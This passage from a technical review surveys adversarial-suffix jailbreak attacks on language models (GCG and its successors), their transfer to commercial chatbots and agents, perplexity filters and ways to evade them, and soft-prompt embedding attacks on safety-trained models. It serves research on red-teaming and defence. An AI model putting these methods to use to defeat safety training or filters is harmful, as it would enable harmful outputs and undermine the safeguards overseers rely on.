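A made-up case shows why sampling swaps across all positions could help. Suppose that 50 of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps would lower the loss, and that all 50 are at two of the 20 positions. AutoPrompt picks one of those two positions in a tenth of its steps and makes no progress in the others. GCG's 512 random swaps include about five of the useful ones on average, and miss all 50 only about once in 150 steps. When AutoPrompt picks a good position, it can compare every useful swap there, so it usually finds a more effective swap than GCG does. But GCG improves the suffix at almost every step.

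Zou and colleagues compared GCG and AutoPrompt with the same settings, which probably put AutoPrompt at a disadvantage. AutoPrompt searches one position at a time, so with k = 256 it has only 256 different swaps to choose from, and a batch of 512 must contain many repeats. A larger k might have narrowed the gap. Zou and colleagues suggest that ARCA would improve if it searched all positions, though they did not test this.

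### Results on the attacked models

To test the attack, Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens each, and 500 harmful requests. They used the first 100 of each against Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from Meta with more thorough safety training. For the strings, the attack controlled the whole user prompt and succeeded only if the model wrote the string exactly. For the requests, any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success.

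| Method | Exact strings, Vicuna | Exact strings, Llama-2 | Requests, Vicuna | Requests, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

PEZ and GBDA failed on every string, even though they optimized 16 prompts at once for each string and kept the best. GCG's lead over the other coordinate search is largest on exact strings, where every output token must be right, and small on requests, where many different replies count as success.

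Later studies found lower success rates for suffixes that GCG optimizes separately for each request to Llama-2. Geisler's group reports 32%, *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports 34%, and *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports 40%. These studies used different requests or different judges of success, which can greatly affect the measured rate. On Llama 3, Geisler's group found 35% and Huang's group found 2%.

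### One suffix for many requests

GCG can also search for a universal suffix, much as Wallace and colleagues searched for universal triggers. It sums the gradients from several requests to make the shortlists and sums the exact losses to choose the swap. It limits the length of each gradient before summing so that no single request dominates. The search starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all the requests from the start.

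Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests to Vicuna and 84% of those to Llama-2. AutoPrompt also reached 98% on Vicuna, but only 35% on Llama-2.

The 84% is odd because suffixes that GCG had optimized for individual requests to Llama-2 worked only 56% of the time. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they optimized a separate suffix for each of 50 requests and tried every suffix on every request. On Llama-2, suffixes worked 34% of the time on the requests they were made for, but the best single suffix worked on 88% of the 50 requests. On Llama 3, the rates were 2% and 18%. Even a suffix picked at random did better on average across the 50 requests than suffixes did on their own requests.

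The result means that GCG's suffixes are far from optimal, since no other suffix could beat the best possible one for a given request. It also means that picking the best of 50 benefits from lucky runs. Rerunning GCG with ten random seeds confirmed that suffixes vary greatly. Some source requests also consistently produced better suffixes than others, so luck explains only part of the difference. Huang and colleagues also suspect that optimizing for the usual target leads to poor solutions. Their 88% is somewhat inflated because they chose the best suffix using the same requests on which they report its success.

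Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied this variation on a larger scale, with 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on each of four models. They measured the suffixes' effect on a model's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. Earlier work had found that adding this vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes refusals of harmful ones rarer. If v is the refusal direction, a the activation for a plain request and a′ the activation after adding a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

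a · v − a′ · v

Suffixes with a strong push were more likely to work on other requests, and requests whose activations were less aligned with v were easier to attack. Similarity of meaning between the original request and the new one accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for and worked on others.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, trace the effect to the last tokens before the reply, which the chat application inserts after the user's message. The attack depends on information flowing from the suffix to those tokens, and more universal suffixes dominate this flow more strongly. Using this finding, they made suffixes up to five times as universal without extra computation. They also built a defence that at least halved the attack's success rate,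 with little loss in the model's usefulness.

### Why nobody had done it sooner

Since GCG is a small extension of earlier methods, Zou and colleagues ask why no such attack already existed. They suggest that researchers had mostly attacked text classifiers, where the main difficulty was avoiding a change to the correct label, so fooling one with gibberish proved very little. They add that getting a model to produce harmful text perhaps became a reasonable goal only once language models were powerful enough.

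This can only be part of the answer, because He and Glass, Wallace's group and Jones's group had all allowed unnatural text and attacked models that generate text. The results for AutoPrompt suggest that these earlier attacks also had a harder goal. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, made Vicuna comply with 95% of requests when it was given an agreeing opening as its target and a large budget of checks. In the tests a month earlier, ARCA had to make Vicuna write a particular toxic phrase, and it succeeded at most 8% of the time. An attacker who only needed Vicuna to comply could have used the older search. GCG's search mattered much more for exact strings and for universal suffixes on Llama-2.

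### Transfer to commercial chatbots

Suffixes optimized on small open models also worked on commercial chatbots, and this result drew the most attention. Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on two sizes of the open chatbot Vicuna, and a third on both Vicuna models and two models of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tested the suffixes on 388 new requests.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
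|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request and "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The highest figures are for an attacker with several tries. In the last row, an attack counted as a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or if a fourth suffix made by joining them end to end did. PaLM-2, a Google model, also generated eight replies to each prompt, and one harmful reply counted as a success.

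Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's replies, is partly a copy of it. Attacks on image classifiers also transfer well between a model and its copies. Longer optimization could reduce transfer. In the run on four models, the attack's success on the commercial models rose during the first half and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models levelled off.

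Transfer to open models was uneven too. The suffixes worked nearly every time on Pythia-12B, but so did asking that model to start its reply with "Sure, here's". Jain and colleagues optimized a suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco, and it succeeded 70% of the time on Falcon, 12% on MPT and 4% on ChatGLM.

### Doubts and replies

In 2024, Meade and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same groups of source models but more kinds of target. They distinguished models trained to refuse only by imitating example replies from those also trained with preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. They measured how much a suffix raised the rate of harmful replies compared with requests without a suffix, and averaged three runs. Three models trained with preference optimization, from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families, showed an average rise of zero.

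Optimizing on such models helped little. Suffixes optimized on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Even suffixes optimized directly on the 13-billion model raised its rate by only 4 percentage points on average.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They say their results do not contradict the earlier measurements and dispute only the claim that transfer is reliable and universal. They also allow that some suffixes may transfer to preference-trained models. Their three runs per group might well have missed the rare suffixes that Huang and colleagues later found by comparing 50.

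In Huang's experiments, choosing the best suffix improved transfer mainly to weaker models. The best transfer rate rose from 50% to 94% on Vicuna and from 22% to 82% on one version of Mistral, an open model. It remained fairly low on Llama-2 and Llama 3. A suffix optimized on Llama 3 with plain GCG succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-3.5, 2% on GPT-4o and 0% on GPT-4.

Huang and colleagues then changed the loss to suppress refusal directly:

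−(1 − β) log p(target | prompt) + β · Σ (v · h)²

Here v is the refusal direction, h runs over the model's internal activations at the last input token, and β sets the balance between the two terms. They also took the target from the model's own reply with its refusal direction removed. With this loss, GCG's transfer rate rose to 86% on GPT-3.5, 30% on GPT-4 and 22% on GPT-4o, so the earlier suffixes had failed to transfer partly because of the loss they were optimized with. Combining the new loss with a different search method, a genetic algorithm, gave a rate of 76% on GPT-4o.

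Transfer also tends to be easier from a well-defended model to a weaker one. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen, a Chinese open model, than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. In tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, suffixes from Llama-2 succeeded on Vicuna 73% of the time, on Mistral 59%, on DeepSeek 25% and on Qwen 5%. Suffixes from the other four models succeeded on Llama-2 at most 1% of the time. An attack counted as a success if the optimized tokens worked either after the request or before it. On Vicuna, 49 of the 73 percentage points came from placing the tokens before the request.

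The newest evidence comes from attacks on AI agents, which use tools such as email on a user's behalf. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) placed instructions in material the agent would read, with 15 optimized tokens before them and 15 after. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the unauthorized action. They optimized the tokens on Qwen3-4B and selected 20 test cases in which the attack had worked on that model at least some of the time.

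| Model | Tokens optimized for one task | Tokens optimized for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |

GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all stayed below 2%. The attack therefore transferred to much larger models in the same family but mostly failed on models outside it. These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2023, because hijacking a tool call is harder than eliciting a harmful reply. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, also describe jailbreak transfer between models as limited, and try to improve it by removing superfluous constraints from the attack.

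### Suffixes that change when someone types them

GCG works with token numbers, but the user of a hosted chatbot can send only text. The attacker has to convert the tokens to a string, which the service's tokenizer then splits into tokens again, and these may differ from the originals. For instance, the search may settle on the token "ca" followed by the token "t", but the tokenizer may encode "cat" as a single token. The model then receives a sequence that the search never tested, and there may be no text that produces the original one.

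Attack programs therefore keep a candidate only if it survives the round trip:

encode(decode(tokens)) = tokens

Early programs applied this test to the suffix alone. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a software library for testing chatbots, notes that tokens can also merge across a boundary, such as the one between the request and the suffix. The library encodes the entire conversation at once to catch these merges. Hofer and colleagues also use a round-trip test, and they allow only printable characters so that the text stays intact in the data formats that agents read.

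In 3,000 GCG runs, the older check rejected 54.7% of candidate sequences and the stricter one rejected 56.4%. At the stricter rate, a program that draws 512 swaps has about 223 left to try. The extra rejections affected 94% of runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check were unreachable. Together with other corrections to token handling, the stricter check raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models.

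Saving an attacked picture changes each pixel value by at most half a level, whereas re-encoding can replace several tokens at once.

A suffix that transfers to a model with a different vocabulary still works after an even larger change, because that model splits the whole string into tokens differently. Zou and colleagues were surprised that this worked. The transfer may work partly because some suffixes contain readable fragments. One included what amounted to an instruction to restate the request after the word "Sure", although the search had started from arbitrary tokens.

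### Filtering out gibberish

Most GCG suffixes still look like noise, which makes them easy to detect. Jain and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The filter rejects any prompt above a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value among the plain AdvBench requests, so none of those requests triggered it. A second version splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and rejects it if any window scores too high.

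The windows help detect a short suffix in a long request. Suppose each token of a 200-token request has a probability of 0.05, which adds 3.0 to the sum, and each of 20 suffix tokens has a probability of 1 in 100,000, which adds 11.5. The average over the whole prompt is only about 3.8, but the average over a window inside the suffix is 11.5.

The basic filter stopped every GCG prompt on four of five models and let through 1% on the fifth. The windowed filter stopped them all. But averaged over the five models, the basic filter also flagged 6% of a standard set of harmless instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 9%. When Vicuna was used to measure perplexity, the rates were 11% and 15%. Jain and colleagues consider these rates too high for a service that would discard flagged prompts, and suggest passing the prompts to further checks instead.

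An attacker who knows about the filter can include perplexity in the loss:

(1 − α) · L_target + α · L_perplexity

With α = 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack was about as effective as sending the plain request. Larger values of α made the attack even less effective. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. At 5 tokens, the success rate fell to 34%.

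An image attacker would expect to satisfy both terms easily by slightly adjusting thousands of pixel values. GCG can change at most 20 tokens, and most swaps that lower one term raise the other. Jain and colleagues caution that the filter's success may reflect the weakness of the optimizers available in 2023. That success also depends on the attack producing gibberish. Hofer and colleagues tested an attack in which one language model writes and revises instructions aimed at another, producing coherent sentences that a perplexity filter is unlikely to reject.

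## How much the gradient tells a token search

A full GCG run computes 500 gradients and checks 256,000 altered suffixes. With so many checks, the search might succeed even if the gradient's shortlists were poor. *Faster-GCG* (2024) argues that GCG needs large batches because the gradient is inaccurate and can leave better tokens off the shortlist. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) also calls the gradient an inaccurate guide to the resulting loss, and notes that checking 512 candidates takes up most of each step.

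Some arithmetic shows how checks can make up for a poor gradient. Suppose that a share q of the candidate swaps would lower the loss. A step that checks B random candidates finds at least one of these with probability

1 − (1 − q)^B

| Share of useful swaps | 5 checks | 32 checks | 512 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 40% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 27.5% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 41% | 97% | nearly 100% |

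If a gradient-based shortlist raises the share of useful swaps from 1% to 10%, a search that checks 5 swaps per step finds a useful one about eight times as often. A search that checks 512 hardly benefits by this measure, which ignores how much each swap lowers the loss. So the gradient's value depends on how common useful swaps are and how many swaps the attacker can check per step.

### Where the useful swaps rank

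Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) compared the gradient's ranking of token swaps with the swaps' true effects in *ADAPT*. Their task was feature visualization, which means finding a prompt that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They used GCG to optimize ten-token prompts for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

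For 50 features, they replayed stored GCG runs. At each prompt in a run, they drew 64 swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and recorded the rank of every swap that raised the activation. The ranks were spread almost evenly, so a token near the top of the 1,024 was hardly more likely to raise the activation than one near the bottom.

The sizes of the improvements were less even, and the top-ranked swaps accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. GCG keeps only the best swap in each batch, so a ranking that occasionally puts a very good swap near the top is useful even if most of its top entries are mediocre.

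The even spread of improvements also applies only within the shortlist, about 0.4% of Gemma's 256,000 tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among the better-ranked tokens. So the gradient helps separate promising tokens from the rest, though it ranks the promising ones poorly.

They also tried tokens to which Gemma gave a high probability at the chosen position. Many of the tokens that helped had middling gradient ranks, and a cluster of them, mostly punctuation and formatting, ranked at the very bottom, where GCG would never shortlist them. But this count includes only swaps that helped, so the cluster may partly reflect which tokens Gemma tends to predict.

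The exact distribution probably doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. A feature may respond to only one token in the vocabulary, which makes that token hard to find, whereas many different suffixes can make a chatbot comply. The token-forcing loss also depends on a whole target text, while this objective is a single internal activation. But the gradient is inaccurate for the same reason in both cases, because every swap is a long jump in embedding space. Measurements by Su, Nakov and Cardie, on passages written to fool a search system, also fit the finding that large gains concentrate at the top.

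### Direction and distance

One proposed repair changes how the search scores each swap. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, point out that GCG's score mixes two quantities. If g is the gradient at the current embedding and Δ is the difference between the new embedding and the current one, the estimated fall in the loss is

−g · Δ = ‖g‖ × ‖Δ‖ × cos φ

where φ is the angle between Δ and the downhill direction. A token can score well because it lies almost straight downhill, or merely because it is far away.

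Suppose the gradient has length 1. Token j is 4 units away at an angle of 60° to the downhill direction, and token k is 1.5 units away, straight downhill. Their scores are 2 and 1.5, so GCG ranks j first. But the swap to j also moves the embedding about 3.5 units sideways, which the score doesn't take into account. Suppose the loss curves upwards equally in all directions, which adds 0.25‖Δ‖² to the straight-line estimate, where Δ is the change in the embedding. Then swapping to j raises the loss by 2, and swapping to k lowers it by about 0.94.

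TAO-Attack therefore filters by direction first, keeping the 256 tokens with the largest cos φ at each position. It then samples from these with probabilities that increase with the original score, so it still favours long jumps among well-aligned tokens. This can't correct the error in the three-token example, because b and c both lie straight downhill from a and the sampling would favour c. Xu and colleagues' bound on the expected loss after a swap also contains a penalty that grows with the square of the distance.

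TAO-Attack also changes the objective. In its first stage, it minimizes

−log p(t | x) + α log p(r | x, t)

where t is the target opening, r is a refusal collected from the model beforehand, and α is 0.2. The second term penalizes prompts after which the model would write the opening and then refuse. A second stage penalizes continuations that repeat the opening but turn out harmless. The researchers tested the parts in several combinations, starting from GCG with a "harmful guidance" target, in which the model's opening words admit that the reply is harmful.

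| Choice of swaps | Objective | Attack success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Harmful guidance | 55% | 702 |
| GCG with weighted sampling | Harmful guidance | 55% | 687 |
| Direction first | Harmful guidance | 65% | 620 |
| Direction first | First stage | 100% | 261 |
| Direction first | Both stages | 100% | 243 |

Filtering by direction added 10 percentage points to the success rate, and weighted sampling alone added nothing. Replacing the objective added another 35 points and more than halved the number of steps. The table has no row for GCG's own scoring with the new objective, so the filter might matter more or less with that objective. All five success rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be in a test of 20 requests. If the test was that size, the filter's gain amounts to two requests.

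The gradient can also help choose which positions to change, though GCG picks them at random. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, examined 1,000 GCG steps and found that the winning swap usually replaced a token whose gradient entry was positive. HotFlip's formula would predict this, since subtracting a positive entry makes the estimated change in loss more negative.

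MAGIC changes tokens only at positions with positive gradient entries. If there are j such positions, it changes √j of them at once. On Llama-2-7B, it raised the attack success rate from GCG's 54% to 74% and ran up to 1.5 times as fast. These gains come from both choosing better positions and changing several tokens per step, so they don't measure the gradient's contribution alone.

### Searching without a gradient

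An attacker can also drop the gradient entirely, though a fair comparison has to keep the rest of the search the same. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used a baseline called RandomToken against classifiers built from language models. It appends ten random tokens to a text and, if the classifier still gives the right answer, replaces all ten with new random tokens, repeating this until it succeeds or uses up its budget. Howe and colleagues designed it to resemble GCG without gradient guidance, but it also lacks GCG's gradual improvement of one suffix.

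That second omission can matter far more. Suppose an attack needs a suitable token at each of ten positions, and one token in 100 is suitable at each. Redrawing all ten tokens at once succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. If each suitable token lowers the loss, a search that changes one position at a time and keeps improvements needs about 100 draws per position, or 1,000 in total. Neither search uses a gradient, so a gap between RandomToken and GCG is weak evidence of how much the gradient contributes.

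*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) uses random search to improve a suffix gradually, changing a few tokens at a time and keeping the changes that help. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) reports that this search reached 100% success on 50 requests from AdvBench. But it placed the suffix inside a long prompt template, written by hand to elicit compliance, so the search started from a much better prompt than a plain request followed by exclamation marks.

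*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) collects published results in which random search with templates had attack success rates of 82% on Llama 2 and 95% on Llama 3, compared with 44% and 9% for GCG. On Vicuna, which is easier to attack, GCG did better, with 90% against 83%. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the template and how much from the search method.

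Rando and Vaiter removed the template and even the request, so their search had to find 100 tokens that would by themselves make a model produce a harmful reply. The search started from a row of exclamation marks and went through the positions in order, trying five random tokens at each and keeping the best only if it lowered the loss. Within 100,000 checks, it succeeded for 90% of the targets on Mistral 7B, 64% on Qwen 2.5 7B, 62% on Llama 2 7B and 52% on Gemma 7B. Successful searches took about 18,000 to 49,000 checks on average, depending on the model.

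The search made only five checks per step, a hundredth of GCG's batch, yet the average loss came close to zero within about 10,000 steps. The arithmetic from the start of this section makes that less surprising. If only 1% of random swaps helped, 10,000 steps of five checks would still produce about 490 improvements, nearly five for each of the 100 token positions. A 100-token string also gives the search more ways to succeed than GCG's usual 20 tokens.

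The success rates were scored generously, because a second model judged replies from throughout each run and only the best one counted. Even so, the attack needed far more checks than random search with a template. Rando and Vaiter take this as evidence that meaningful text in the prompt makes the search easier. Their results show that a search without gradients can work, but they did not run GCG on the same problem, so we can't tell what a gradient would have added.

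Other ways of proposing tokens without a gradient give mixed results. BEAST builds a prompt from left to right, choosing from tokens that are likely under a language model and keeping several of the best partial prompts at each step. On 486 features, Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG produced the stronger activation 56.4% of the time and BEAST 43.6%. GCG did better on features from the model's early layers, and BEAST was slightly ahead in the last layers. But BEAST had a success rate of zero against Llama 2's safety training in the results that Nurlanov and colleagues collected.

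Nurlanov and colleagues made the closest comparison of gradient and random proposals. The core of their method, RAILS, generates random one-token swaps, checks them all and moves to the best. GCG also checks its swaps and moves to the best, but it uses the gradient to propose them. The researchers ran both methods against Llama 2 with a 20-token suffix, the ordinary token-forcing loss and 250,000 checks. RAILS succeeded 42 ± 4% of the time and GCG 45 ± 5%.

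The gradient therefore made little measurable difference at close to GCG's original budget. The two ranges overlap, so a gap of several points in either direction is still possible. The two searches may also have differed in more than how they proposed candidates. Nurlanov and colleagues do not say whether both started from the same string, and RAILS normally checks 1,024 candidates per step. At that batch size, 250,000 checks would allow 244 steps, while GCG's usual batch of 512 would allow 488.

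Random proposals also help when the attacker wants a suffix to transfer to other models. Summing gradients over several models works only if they share a vocabulary. RAILS changes the text itself, which each model's tokenizer then splits, so it can optimize one suffix on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together. Suffixes optimized on all three succeeded on 82.9% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.2% of requests to Gemini Pro 1.5, with up to 20 attempts at each request. Suffixes optimized on a single model reached at most 70.7% and 31.7%.

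### The starting string, the objective and the final choice

Other parts of the attack, such as the starting string, can change the success rate by much more than three points. Xu and colleagues tested I-GCG, an improved version of GCG that normally starts from a suffix already optimized on an easier request. Starting from that suffix, it succeeded on every request to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B within 500 steps. From a fixed starting suffix, it succeeded on 68% of requests to Llama-2-7B and 80% of requests to Mistral-7B, even with up to 1,000 steps.

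Chance also affects how well a search does. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from two starting prompts, one written by a language model and one made of random tokens. The language model's prompt led to a higher activation in 62% of comparisons. But runs from the same prompt also ended far apart, with a median spread of 20% of the highest activation that the feature reached in ordinary text. Comparing proposal rules with only one run each could therefore easily make the worse one look better.

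The objective has comparably large effects, as Geisler and colleagues found when they replaced GCG's fixed target with scored replies. Most of the gain in TAO-Attack also came from its new objective.

RAILS shows that an attacker can gain a lot even after the search has finished. It stores every suffix it has checked, then selects the 50 with the lowest loss and 50 good ones from different points in the run. It generates replies to these 100 and uses a classifier to find which suffixes elicited harmful text. This selection accounts for most of the difference between the core method's 42% success rate and the full method's 80%. Allowing only one final attempt instead of several lowered the full method's rate to 78%. Removing a stricter loss, which penalizes a suffix heavily as soon as the model's most likely reply departs from the target, lowered it to 77%.

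The searches often found a working suffix and then replaced it with one that had a lower loss. This makes the final success rate a rough measure of how much the gradient helps. If two searches reach a low loss but the model refuses after writing the target, their success rates will be similar even if one needed only a tenth as many checks.

### Predicting the gradient

Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested what happens to GCG when its gradient is only approximate. Their method replaces the backward pass with a linear formula:

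ĝ = A h + b

Here h is a vector of the model's activations from partway through the forward pass, and ĝ is the predicted gradient. The matrix A and the vector b were fitted to true gradients computed along earlier GCG runs. The attacker therefore still needs the model's weights, and has to fit a new predictor for each model and objective.

GCG with the predicted gradient keeps the original objective, exact checks and acceptance rule, and changes only the proposed tokens. Ciosek and colleagues also tried predicted gradients in PGD attacks on the prompt's embeddings, where the gradient sets each step directly. The table gives attack success rates for ten steps of PGD on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

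| Model | GCG, exact | GCG, predicted | PGD, exact | PGD, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 72.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 49.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% | 35.6% | 3.9% |

The approximation did no measurable harm to GCG but ruined PGD, probably because GCG checks the true loss of every proposal, so a bad prediction wastes some checks but rarely spoils the suffix. PGD takes each predicted step without checking it, and the errors accumulate. The two attacks used predictors fitted to different data, which may also explain part of the difference.

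The GCG result could mean that the predictions preserve the useful part of the gradient, or that the choice of proposals matters so little that random ones would have done as well. The study's random baseline can't distinguish between these explanations because it draws one random suffix per request and performs no search. It succeeded on 5.9% of requests to Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% of those to Llama-2-7B. Ciosek and colleagues state that this baseline is not GCG with random proposals, because it omits the exact checks.

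The predicted gradient let GCG process 1.5 to 3 times as many prompts per second, so computing gradients must have taken at least a third of the running time in these experiments. The original GCG runs 512 forward passes for every gradient, so removing the backward pass would save almost no time. Prediction speeds up the attack most when the attacker checks few candidates per step, which is also when good proposals should matter most.

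### What a fair test would need

A fair test would run one search program and change only the rule that proposes swaps. Four rules would be enough to separate the explanations:

- GCG's shortlist from the exact gradient
- a shortlist from a predicted gradient
- a fixed shortlist, averaged from many earlier gradients, which ignores the current prompt
- random draws from all permitted tokens

If the fixed shortlist performed as well as the exact gradient, the useful information would be a general preference for certain tokens. The search's success would come entirely from the exact checks if random draws performed as well too.

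All four versions would need the same objective, starting string, suffix length, batch size and acceptance rule. They should also share a filter for tokens that change when someone types them, since random draws probably include more of these. The compute budget should count backward passes as well as checks. Each version would also need many random seeds and requests, because runs from the same start can end with very different results.

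The researchers should repeat the test with batch sizes from about 5 to 512 and report both the success rate and the loss reached after different amounts of compute. If exact checks can substitute for the gradient, its advantage should be largest in the small batches.

Nurlanov and colleagues match the loss, suffix length and number of checks in their comparison, but test only one model and one large budget. Ciosek and colleagues keep the rest of GCG fixed in their experiment, but don't include a control with random proposals.

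## Attacks on embeddings, and training models against them

An attacker who can feed embeddings straight into a model does not need to shortlist token swaps or check them exactly. The gradient exists everywhere in embedding space, and the attacker can take steps as small as they like. The embeddings never have to be converted back to text, so there is no relaxation gap. PGD on embeddings beat GCG on every model that Ciosek and colleagues tested.

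### Soft prompts as a training method

Soft prompts began as a cheap way to adapt a model to a task. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few trainable embeddings P in front of a text X and adjusted only those, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimize

−log p(Y | P, X)

where Y is the correct answer. This is the token-forcing loss with a harmless target.

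They tested the method on T5, a family of Google models, using eight language-understanding tasks. On the smaller models, retraining all the weights worked better. At 11 billion parameters the two methods did equally well, even though a soft prompt of five tokens adjusts only 20,480 numbers. At that size, even one soft token gave strong results.

When Lester and colleagues looked up the real tokens nearest to a trained embedding, they often found related words, such as several forms of "technology". But the prompts as a whole made little sense.

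The idea is also linked to adversarial reprogramming, an image attack in which an attacker surrounds each picture with a fixed pattern of pixels that makes a classifier do a different job, such as reading digits. Neekhara and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, point out that this version needs continuous inputs, so they trained a mapping between vocabularies instead. Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021), in *WARP*, returned to continuous inputs by training the prompt's embeddings, and present their method as a form of adversarial reprogramming.

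### The same method against safety training

To turn prompt tuning into an attack, it is enough to change the target. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, append free embeddings to a harmful request, start them at the embeddings of exclamation marks, and repeat

e ← e − α · sign(∇ₑL)

Here L is the token-forcing loss for a reply that opens by agreeing, and the step size α is 0.001. This is PGD without the projection, since nothing limits how far the embeddings can move. Each step changes every free position, whereas a GCG step changes one token. The researchers left the request's embeddings unchanged because changing them might overfit the attack and spoil the reply.

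The model gave the agreeing opening after nine steps on average, which takes 18 passes through the network, nine forward and nine backward. A full GCG run takes about 14,000 times as many passes. Each step changes any number in an embedding by at most 0.001, so nine steps change it by at most 0.009.

A model can begin its reply by agreeing without going on to say anything harmful, so Schwinn and colleagues measured success in two ways. The first judges only the reply from the first step at which the model gives the agreeing opening. The second checks replies at 20 points during a 200-step run and counts the attack as successful if any of them is harmful.

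| Model | First agreeing reply, 1 embedding | First agreeing reply, 20 embeddings | Any reply, 1 embedding | Any reply, 20 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.8% | 68.5% | 89.4% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 93.7% | 93.3% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 93.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 99.4% |

In tests by Zou and colleagues, GCG had a 56% success rate on Llama 2. An embedding attack on the same model easily produces the opening, but its first agreeing reply still failed in about a third of cases or more. Those failures come from the objective or from the scoring, which searched replies for typical refusal phrases, so a better search over tokens would not remove them.

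When Schwinn and colleagues trained one set of embeddings to work on many requests, the set from the end of the run did worse than earlier ones. On Vicuna, using 20 embeddings instead of five lowered the final success rate from 87.1% to 71.2%. The optimization seems to use the extra embeddings to fit the opening of the target response.

The conference version of *Soft Prompt Threats* repeats the test on requests from HarmBench, using a trained judge instead of the phrase list. It adds two models with circuit breakers, a defence that had kept the success rate of almost every attack near zero in its developers' own evaluation. The embedding attack succeeded on every request for all five models, where one success in 20 replies was enough. It ran for 2,000 steps on the two defended models and 200 on the others.

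### Who can do this, and what it proves

Only someone who holds the weights can mount the attack, either because the developer published them or because they leaked. A chatbot service that accepts text offers no way to enter an embedding. (Image inputs come close, as the attacks by Carlini and colleagues showed.)

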